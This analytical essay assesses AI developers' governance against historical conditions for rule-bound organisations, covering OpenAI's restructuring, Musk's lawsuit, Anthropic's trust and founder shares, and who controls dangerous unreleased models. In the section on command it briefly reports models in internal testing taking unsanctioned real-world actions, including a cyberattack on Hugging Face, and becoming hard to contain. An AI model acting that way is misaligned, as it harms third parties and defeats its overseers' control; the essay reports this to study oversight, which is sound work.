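The nonprofit's power to approve changes is a weaker check than it seems, because its board overlaps almost entirely with the company's. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by an advocacy coalition that had opposed the original plan, points out that the two boards had the same directors, with one exception. Directors who voted for a change at the company could then approve it at the nonprofit. The exception was Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee, who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Both attorneys general required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, so an assessor should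 now find at least two, but two directors cannot block a change that the others support.

California Attorney General Bonta's office gets three weeks' notice of major changes but cannot veto them. That may be long enough to go to court, and Not For Private Gain expects that the attorneys general could also act if the safety committee let a dangerous model out for commercial reasons. However, the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds its Class N shares, and Bonta let the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give them up. Giving them up is not on the list of acts that require notice, although it might count as a change of control.

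The safety committee's authority has a similar weakness. OpenAI must tell Bonta before making any material change to it, but doesn't need his consent. A document from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers, but it appears not to be public, according to Not For Private Gain. Without reading it, an assessor cannot tell how far the powers extend or whether a later change has narrowed them.

Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If votes followed ownership, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have required the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The nonprofit would then have chosen the replacement. The shareholders' power is therefore a modest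 threat, though perhaps enough to worry a director who had angered every large investor.

An outsider's consent also protects the public less if the outsider wants something else from the company. In the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California, and the document describes at length the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. A future attorney general who wanted to enforce the safety terms would have to weigh the risk of driving away a large employer.

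### Has a rule gone against OpenAI's leaders and held?

The restructuring is the closest OpenAI has come to a yes on question 1d. Its leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control, two officials they could not remove opposed them, and the nonprofit kept control. But the two sides bargained, so nobody had to obey a ruling. OpenAI's leaders also got much of what they wanted. According to Not For Private Gain, the mission came before profit under the old structure. It now has to come first only in decisions on safety and security, and the company no longer caps its investors' profits.

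Nobody yet knows whether the nonprofit would use its new powers against the company's leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, a critic of the deal, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to in 2023 when it removed Altman, although it cited his lack of candour rather than the mission. Weissman is right that an unused power does not show control, but it does not show that control is absent either. Better evidence would be the safety committee stopping a release that Altman wanted, and the model staying unreleased after staff and investors had complained.

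A federal court might have answered the question after Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024. He claimed that they had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business. The defendants replied that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, left when his co-founders refused, and sued only after starting a rival company, xAI. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

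On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. As Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains, he had three years to bring his main claim, so the dispute was about when that period began. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit business in 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to settle this before the trial, because it was a question of fact.

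The jury's verdict was advisory, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the judge still had to rule in writing. She said in court that she accepted the verdict. Fortune (2026) reports that she saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

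The case supports a yes to question 1a for disputes that the law recognises. Musk, a founder and one of the richest people in the world, took his former colleagues before a judge whom none of them could remove, and he lost because of a time limit that applies to everyone. OpenAI's claim that he was trying to hurt a competitor doesn't weaken this evidence, because people who go to court for selfish reasons can still strengthen a rule that protects others. North and colleagues argue that conflicts over English land were more often between members of the elite than between the nobility and the king. Many of the changes in land law also came from royal courts competing for cases and revenue.

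Musk could sue as a founder and donor, but an ordinary ChatGPT user who thought OpenAI had abandoned its mission would have to persuade an attorney general to act. The yes to question 1a therefore applies only to a small group of people.

The verdict is easy to misread in either direction on question 1d. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision, while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit a technical defence. The Decoder reports that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing, so the jurors did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises or that it had broken them. Because Altman and Brockman won, they did not have to show that they would obey a ruling they disliked.

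A victory for Musk would have been a much harder test. If the judge had ordered Altman off the board, OpenAI would have faced something like the 2023 crisis again, this time with a court behind the decision. Employees could still have threatened to leave for Microsoft, but neither a letter from them nor a change of mind by the directors could have reversed the order.

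## Testing the second condition on life beyond the leaders

If a judge had ordered Altman off OpenAI's board, his successor would have taken over a company that had already made many promises. The second condition, perpetual life, concerns whether the successor would have had to keep them. An assessor testing it has to consider future leaders, who may not have joined the company yet.

A corporation can meet the condition, unlike a partnership, because the law treats it as a person that can own property and owe debts. But the exception North and colleagues made in 2006 for majority owners still applies. A founder with most of the votes may be able to sell, merge or dissolve the company, even if its charter gives it perpetual life.

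### Why a long life is not enough

Many of Rome's imperial institutions lasted for centuries, yet North and colleagues call them durable rather than perpetual. Emperors left wills that divided their property and sometimes named the next emperor. Their successors routinely ignored these wills and occasionally killed the named heir. An agreement with one emperor was worth little under the next, because no emperor had to honour his predecessor's acts.

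Medieval lenders ran a similar risk. Kings often felt no obligation to repay what their predecessors had borrowed, so a loan to the crown was in effect a loan to one man. The British state eventually dealt with this by making its debts the responsibility of the "king-in-parliament", a body that outlived any particular king or member of parliament.

The test is therefore whether today's leaders can bind their successors. North and colleagues give the example of an insurance contract that falls due after everyone who signed it has died, for the benefit of people not yet born (p. 159). A promise about the safety of future AI models is much the same, because most of the people it protects did not sign it and those who will have to keep it may still be at school.

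Perpetual life is also a matter of degree. A Roman emperor could dissolve any organisation, but doing so had drawbacks for him, which gave the organisation some protection. An assessor should record how hard a promise is to undo as well as who can undo it.

### The king's two bodies and the need for consent

In the thirteenth century, popes, bishops and kings swore not to give away the property of the church, the diocese or the kingdom without the consent of the corporate body that owned it. Kings later resisted this idea by claiming that their power came directly from God. On that view, no king could bind his successor, so a new king could take back land that an earlier one had sold.

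The doctrine of the king's two bodies offered a solution, as the Duchy of Lancaster shows. When Henry IV became king in 1399, Parliament let him keep the duchy as his own property, separate from the crown's. Edward IV, of the rival house of York, tried to claim it as his own too when he seized power, but Parliament turned it into a corporation that the king directed by virtue of his office (p. 162).

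Separating the king from his office was not enough, because he could promise to respect the distinction and then ignore it unless somebody had the power to refuse him. North and colleagues argue that the promise became credible only when there were at least two lasting entities, the ruler's office and a body whose consent he needed (pp. 163–164). That body also had to outlive its members, so the right to consent was attached to offices such as duke, earl or bishop. When a bishop died, the king still needed the consent of his successor.

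The medieval church tried to restrain its popes in this way and failed. The Council of Constance, which met in 1414 while rival popes divided the church, gave ultimate authority to general councils. Councils were supposed to meet regularly, but by the middle of the century the popes had stopped calling them. A council that never met could not refuse the popes anything, so they did not need to abolish its authority. A company's leader could similarly try to sideline an oversight body if he decided when it met, what it learned or whether its empty seats got filled.

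State treasuries in the early United States had a smaller version of this problem. Every state had a treasurer, but in almost every state the accounts and the money in them legally belonged to him. When a treasurer died or left, officials had to audit his accounts, which often did not balance, and the state could spend years in court. His successor started a new set of accounts that listed the claims against the former treasurer as money the state had yet to collect. Although the office was permanent, the treasury did not formally outlast the treasurer (p. 167). Giving the treasury its own accounts did not end fraud, but it made it easier to stop treasurers from taking risks with the state's money.

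### Four questions about the next leader

| Question | Documents to read | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2a. Is everyone unable to dissolve, merge or recharter the company alone? | Charter; votes held by each shareholder; voting agreements | Thousands of shareholders, one of whom has most of the votes |
| 2b. Have promises been kept after leaders changed or costs rose? | Dated versions of each policy; budgets and audits; statements by former staff | A promise that nobody has yet had a reason to break |
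| 2c. Must a second lasting body consent to fundamental changes? | Charter; trust agreements and their amendment clauses; records of meetings and vacancies | A body that must consent but that the leader can replace or leave unfilled |
| 2d. Do powers belong to offices and not to named persons? | Membership rules of any voting company; proxies; shareholder agreements | An office that only one person has ever held |

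Question 2a restores the exception for majority owners. Rome would have failed 2b, the church 2c, and the state treasuries 2d. Question 2c overlaps with 1c, which covers whether the consenting party stands outside the rule, but 2c also requires that the party be able to outlast its present members.

Anthropic is a useful company to test because its founders have planned for their own departure in unusual detail.

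### Who could dissolve or sell Anthropic

Drawing on the final prospectus, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the shareholders elect the other three. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the shareholders' vote, so in practice the founders can choose those three.

Neither majority is enough on its own to dissolve, merge or recharter the company. Under Delaware law, these acts normally need a board resolution and then a shareholder vote. The founders can win the shareholder vote but can appoint only three of the seven directors. The trust's four directors could pass a resolution, but the founders could then vote it down.

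No founder can use the Class F share alone either. It belongs to a company with seven members, and Lichtenberg reports that if a majority of them cannot agree, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A shares. Suppose 60 percent of the Class A votes went against a merger while the founders were deadlocked. The Class F votes would divide in the same proportion, so the public shareholders would decide the matter. This rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences before a vote.

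The protection gets weaker as founders leave. A majority of all seven is four, but if only three were left in the founders' company, two who agreed, perhaps Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, could control 50.1 percent of the votes. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in that company. An assessor should also find out who can vote the share during those 90 days, when only one or two founders may remain.

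The answer to 2a is currently yes, because no one acting alone can dissolve, merge or recharter Anthropic. This answer needs checking again each time a founder leaves.

The founders acquired this power recently. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* describes a request to shareholders to approve the new structure, which suggests that the founders could not rewrite the company's charter by themselves in 2026. They will seldom have to ask other shareholders again, because their own votes are enough for shareholder approval as long as they agree among themselves.

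Anthropic has also planned for the period after the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. One group will be up for election each year, so replacing most of a seven-member board would normally take at least two elections. Companies once used this arrangement to block hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have dropped it this century, which has made them more responsive to shareholders. Staggered elections would help Anthropic's promises last but would also make a bad board harder to remove.

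### Whether Anthropic's trust has real power

The trust looks like the second lasting body that 2c requires. It has five seats, and the trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and the trust's special Class T share has no expiry date. The trustees are separate from the board, so different people propose and approve a change.

Their power is indirect, however. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can advise, and they can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so the trustees cannot order them to block a merger or hold back a model. But four directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees have substantial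 power if they are willing to use it.

It is harder to establish whether anyone can take that power away. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examined the charter shortly before Anthropic filed for its public offering. It found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Under the charter then in force, converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain acts, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

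But the charter was only part of the arrangement. As loops noted, any means of dismantling the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October 2026. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might have bound the trust to choose directors in a particular way. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

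The terms of amendment therefore matter more than the trust's powers. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, needing that support restrains them somewhat, because staff who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse to help weaken it. But employees also depend on the company for their jobs, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. The trustees would thus be weakest in a dispute where the founders were popular with staff.

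Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, attributes to Harvard Law an argument that the danger lies instead with outside investors. Gioino was writing in June, months before the filing set out the founders' majority. The argument becomes more serious once the Class F share is gone. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, before counting the underwriters' extra shares, in stock that carries no vote on general matters. If they sold it to unaffiliated buyers, it would generally become voting stock. A future majority could therefore be made up of quite different shareholders from those who vote today.

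Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, but he sees it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The backgrounds of the trustees Lichtenberg lists give some support to this view. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on national security. They may be well able to stand up to a chief executive but still need outside help to tell whether a model is dangerous.

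The trust has already lost its board majority without anyone overruling it. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter of the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. The trustees themselves had left the seat empty, so this was not a manoeuvre by the founders, but for more than four months the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

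Two details of the new structure could give the founders influence over appointments. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four board seats has an additional approval requirement. If the founders can withhold that approval, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats by themselves. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. The notice doesn't let her veto a candidate, but it gives her time to argue against one.

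The answer to 2c is therefore a qualified yes. Ordinarily, a fundamental change needs the support of a board whose majority the trust elects, but a large enough coalition does not seem to need the trust's consent if it changes the trust first. KSL reports that if the trust lost its special stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions require directors to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, which leaves a new board a lot of discretion.

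### Powers that belong to named people

Anthropic's result on 2d is mixed. A trustee's vote passes to whoever next holds the seat. But the Class F share is tied to particular people, because its votes belong to a company whose initial members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

Ben Mann is missing from the list, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026). Being a co-founder is therefore not enough to get a vote. An impersonal rule would have given a vote to everyone who met some published description, such as having founded the company and still working there.

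The founders' power also does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. Unlike the early state treasurers, who controlled public money as if it were their own, Anthropic's founders can keep control after giving up nearly all their money.

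Failing 2d may be the lesser evil here. If Anthropic had attached the Class F share to the office of chief executive, it would have met the criterion, but every future chief executive would have had 50.1 percent of the votes. Personal control that lapses when the founders go is probably safer for outsiders than a permanent office with the same power. An assessor should record both that the power is personal and that it expires.

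Smaller personal powers can be easy to miss. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from papers filed with the prospectus, that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. It matters whether this right would return to the charities when he left, pass to the next chief executive or stay with him.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Musk's companies

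OpenAI has no equivalent of the founders' share. The OpenAI Foundation's powers over the company do not lapse when any particular person leaves. Altman cannot recharter or sell the company alone, so OpenAI passes 2a and does better than Anthropic on 2d.

On paper, the foundation is also better placed to withhold consent than Anthropic's trust, because it can refuse a change of mission directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors. But the foundation's board overlaps with the company's, so consent would be easier to get because some of the people asking for it would also be deciding whether to give it. Anthropic's trustees have less power to refuse, but they are different people from the directors who would be asking.

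OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's consent, even if a new attorney general takes office or the company's leadership changes. That comes close to the medieval solution of giving an office, rather than a person, the right to consent, though it covers only the promises in the agreement.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is the clearest case of the exception for majority owners. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, the same kind of company as Anthropic. Nevada records show that it had given up that status by May 2024. It merged with X, the social network Musk also controlled, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, took it over in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats SpaceX as xAI's owner. In about three years xAI lost its stated public purpose and its independence, and Musk controlled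 both companies in each merger.

An assessor therefore has to test SpaceX too, because a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary can normally rewrite its charter. In 2016, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that a trust of Musk's held 54 percent of its stock and 78 percent of its votes. These percentages change as SpaceX issues shares, so any assessment should include the current ones. As long as Musk has a majority of the votes, SpaceX and xAI fail 2a. They also fail 2d, because the power belongs to him personally rather than to the office of chief executive. If the directors appointed another chief executive, Musk could use his votes to replace the directors.

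Other shareholders can still sue if a controlling owner arranges a merger on unfair terms, and a court may award them money. This protects the value of their shares but not a safety promise, because every investor can receive a fair price in a merger that leaves the new owner free to drop the promise. If Musk died, his votes would pass according to his own arrangements. Roman emperors wanted to pass on their powers in the same way, but a modern heir could go to court to enforce the will.

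### What happened to two safety promises

Charters show only what leaders are allowed to do, so an assessor testing 2b needs to know what leaders did when a promise became hard to keep or the people who made it left.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team that was to use it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share.

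In its defence, OpenAI can say that the four years run until July 2027, so a slow start was not necessarily a breach, and that it moved the research to other teams rather than ending it. But it published no schedule for the 20 percent and no accounts that would let an outsider check it. The pledge also depended heavily on two people. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the pledge and when the team closed, so a change of chief executive cannot explain what happened. Unless OpenAI can show that it supplied the computing power, the assessor should count this against it under 2b.

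At Anthropic, the same leaders who had made a safety commitment withdrew it when keeping it threatened to put the company behind its competitors. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders with a say over the Class F share, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

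To its credit, Anthropic made this change openly. Its policy had always allowed amendments, so a defender could say that the company followed its own rules and that nobody was entitled to rely on the old version forever. But a promise that its makers can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is mostly a statement of their current intentions. Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trustees could not block them. Anthropic's leaders can still delay a model they think is dangerous, but the next chief executive would not be obliged to do so.

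Anthropic did better on a third promise. In 2023 it said the trust would come to elect a majority of the board, and Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026, the month the company dropped the pause commitment. The founders gave up real power over the board, although they gained 50.1 percent of the shareholders' vote later that year.

The two Anthropic promises probably fared differently in large part because of their form. The right to elect directors was in the charter, and it belonged to trustees who could complain, and perhaps sue, if the company ignored it. The pause commitment was in a policy that the board could rewrite, and no outside body held a right to it. OpenAI's pledge of computing power had the same weakness, but a contract could have fixed it. The company could have promised its nonprofit a fixed share of computing power, with regular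 audits and no way to cancel without the consent of directors who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The pledge could then have stayed in force after Sutskever and Leike left.

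## Testing the third condition on the most dangerous models

A contract could have protected OpenAI's safety research from a new chief executive, but it would not have determined who commands OpenAI's models. The third condition, consolidated control of the military, is about command. North and colleagues think it is probably the hardest condition for a natural state to meet and find it the hardest concept in their book to understand (p. 172).

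### Why control of force is so hard

Whoever holds all the force in a society can rob everyone else. A lord who hands his soldiers to a national army can no longer use them to defend his land if that army comes for it. So two unusual things must happen together: one organisation must hold the weapons, and the powerful people who don't hold them must feel safe (pp. 169–170). A faction that seizes the weapons achieves only the first, so the result is a tyranny.

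The first countries to meet the condition took a long time to do so. In the mid-seventeenth century the Dutch fought England with a navy under five or more admirals, and each province had its own admiralty. Britain, France and the Dutch had all consolidated control by 1800.

The political scientist Robert Bates suggested a simpler way for the unarmed to be safe. A ruler with soldiers will protect merchants as long as taxing them for years pays better than robbing them once. North and colleagues accept this logic but note that rulers always had this motive, so it cannot explain why some European states changed when they did. They think a ruler's promise to leave merchants alone holds only when the merchants are strong and well organised (p. 175).

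### Four signs that control is missing

A country can have a professional army and a civilian government and still lack political control of the military. Page 170 of the book gives four signs of this:

1. Civilian leaders need the military's active support to win or keep office.
2. Serving officers sit in the civilian government, for example as legislators.
3. The military owns major economic assets that it can buy or sell without civilian consent.
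4. The military picks its own chiefs.

All four are matters of degree, and North and colleagues believe that many societies today, if not most, fall short. A long peace does not prove that a society meets them. North and colleagues cite Bates on the Nuer of Sudan and Ethiopia, who seldom fought because everyone expected the victim's relatives to take revenge. Similarly, an AI developer's models may be poorly controlled even if nobody has misused them yet.

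The book's remedy is to divide the decisions. Commanders decide how to fight, while a separate body decides when to fight and how much to spend on fighting (p. 171). That body can enforce the division because it controls the money, but it needs the support of powerful organisations that have no weapons. In an AI developer, research managers would decide how to train a model, and somebody else would decide whether to train it, who may use it and how much to spend.

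### What corresponds to force in a company

Models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities are the closest match to an army. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

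The comparison with an army fails partly because a model may act without any order, whereas an army takes orders from people, even if they are sometimes the wrong people. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Having one known authority decide who may use a model would not by itself have prevented these actions.

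The other failure concerns the third condition, under which North and colleagues want military power kept apart from economic power. A developer's most dangerous model may also be the most useful for its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data. This is like an army also running the country's largest factory. A developer cannot separate dangerous uses from productive ones by moving them to different departments, so it has to control what each user may do with the model.

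Computing power is easier to count than dangerous abilities, and a developer needs a great deal of it. But chips are harmless until someone runs a dangerous model on them, and the same chips serve ordinary customers. Anyone who steals a finished model can run it on chips the developer doesn't control. Computing power therefore resembles the treasury more than the army. In early modern Europe, new weapons and fortifications made war so expensive that rulers needed much more revenue, and those who controlled it gained a say in war. Whoever approves a developer's computing budget could have a similar say over training.

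Key staff resemble soldiers because a leader cannot act without them, at least for now. But their main threat is to leave, not to attack as an army would, and the threat to leave has limits. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but also that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Staff who could copy or run a dangerous model without permission hold something like force. The rest are better placed to discipline whoever commands the models than to use force themselves.

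The questions below therefore treat dangerous models as the military, computing power as the treasury, and most staff as one of the groups that might limit how both are used.

### Four questions about command

| Question | Documents to read | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 3a. Is all access to the strongest models under one known authority? | Access rules and records; contracts with early testers and cloud suppliers | A chief executive who is formally in charge but has no full list of users |
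| 3b. Are decisions to train, use or release a model, and the budget, separate from running the work? | Board minutes; committee powers; approvals of training runs and computing budgets | A committee that can stop a release but not internal use |
| 3c. Does someone other than the people they check appoint and dismiss the safety and security chiefs? | Employment contracts; reporting lines; records of appointments and departures | A safety chief who reports to the board but whom the chief executive can dismiss |
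| 3d. Can people without access to the models penalise misuse? | Laws; contracts with penalties; agreements with outside evaluators | Evaluators whose access the company can end |

Question 3a comes from the requirement for a single command, 3b from the division of decisions, 3c from the fourth sign and 3d from the need for unarmed groups to discipline the military. The first two signs apply poorly to companies. Chief executives commonly sit on their companies' boards, so nearly every company would fail a test that banned "officers in government". A narrower version is still useful. A board is in trouble if it cannot dismiss the head of research without losing the ability to run the company.

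### The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

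The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the stronger models existed. An Anthropic mathematician had also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the gap between internal and public models was already visible.

On 3a, each company appears to have a single authority over its own models, since its executives can decide who gets them. It is much less clear to outsiders how many people inside can use the models, and under what rules. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in an August risk report, explaining that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. That is a reasonable account of how research works, but outsiders learned about the model because Anthropic told them. For the authority to be "known" in the sense of 3a, they should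 not have to depend on the company's willingness to disclose.

Mills also describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would help with 3a by reducing the number of people who could misuse them. But it would also leave the most powerful models with a few companies whose staff, according to Mills, fear that executives will put profit before safety. In North, Wallis and Weingast's terms, this would consolidate control without giving the unarmed any assurance. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

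Internal-only models also reveal a gap in 3b. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but that power does not cover a model that OpenAI uses every day to write code or build the next model and never intends to release. The committee's other powers may go further, but they do not appear to be public. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who approved a dangerous use, but they would have to find out about it first.

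Question 3c has the least public evidence. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This suggests that executives can close a team with a safety-related purpose, though this team did not necessarily act as a check on them. By contrast, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The extra staff are useful, but whoever reassigned them can presumably reverse the decision.

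Neither case shows who can dismiss the head of safety or security, so the answer to 3c should be "unknown" for both companies. For a clear yes, Anthropic would need something like a rule that only directors elected by the trust can dismiss its security chief. OpenAI could give the same power to directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board.

### Amodei's training delay

On 30 November 2026, six days after Mills's report, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the announcement that gives two main purposes: better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better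 alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence of caution than a pause earlier in the year, when Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The earlier pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

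The delay is much weaker evidence of control by rule. A general who decides not to attack may be wise, but he still decides when to fight. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone outside Anthropic's management could have imposed the delay or could prevent training from resuming. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January, so the judgement remains its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes "to formalize" them over time.

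In February, Anthropic dropped its written commitment to pause, and in November it paused anyway. Its defenders can fairly say that its leaders did not need a written promise to act responsibly. But a less cautious successor would be as free to lower the company's standard as they were to raise it in November.

OpenAI's decisions have looked similar. When it introduced new safety practices and slowed the release of Astra in August, Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said that month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Each company was judging its own models, and neither needed another body's permission to decide differently.

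The length of the delay makes Amodei's sincerity easier to believe. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The delay therefore has not yet shown what Anthropic's leaders would do if caution angered shareholders.

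Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead an employee to speak out. That offers some protection, but it relies on an employee taking a personal risk. If the company were under rules, it would have to prove the delay to someone entitled to ask.

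The 14-day wait that Amodei announced alongside the delay comes closer to a rule. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research to make future models more capable. The length is fixed in advance, so a breach would be easier to identify than a breach of a promise to be careful. Like the term limit of Rome's first consuls, the wait will become believable only if Anthropic keeps to it, ideally with published dates and while a competitor pulls ahead. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and decides for itself which models count. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

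For 3b, the delay should count as a cautious use of discretion, and the answer for Anthropic remains no. A future delay would support a yes if a separate body ordered it under a published standard, or refused to let Amodei end it when he wanted to.

### Who could penalise misuse

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His plan included embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators.

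Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that invites them in. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators who earn far less than the staff beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says the evaluation organisation METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

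Karpf's argument about pay is speculative, and better salaries from an independent fund could address it. His point about authority is stronger, because an evaluator who finds misuse can report it, but the report leads to a penalty only if someone else can act on it. Evaluators may still make penalties possible, since investors, courts and directors cannot respond to misuse they never hear about.

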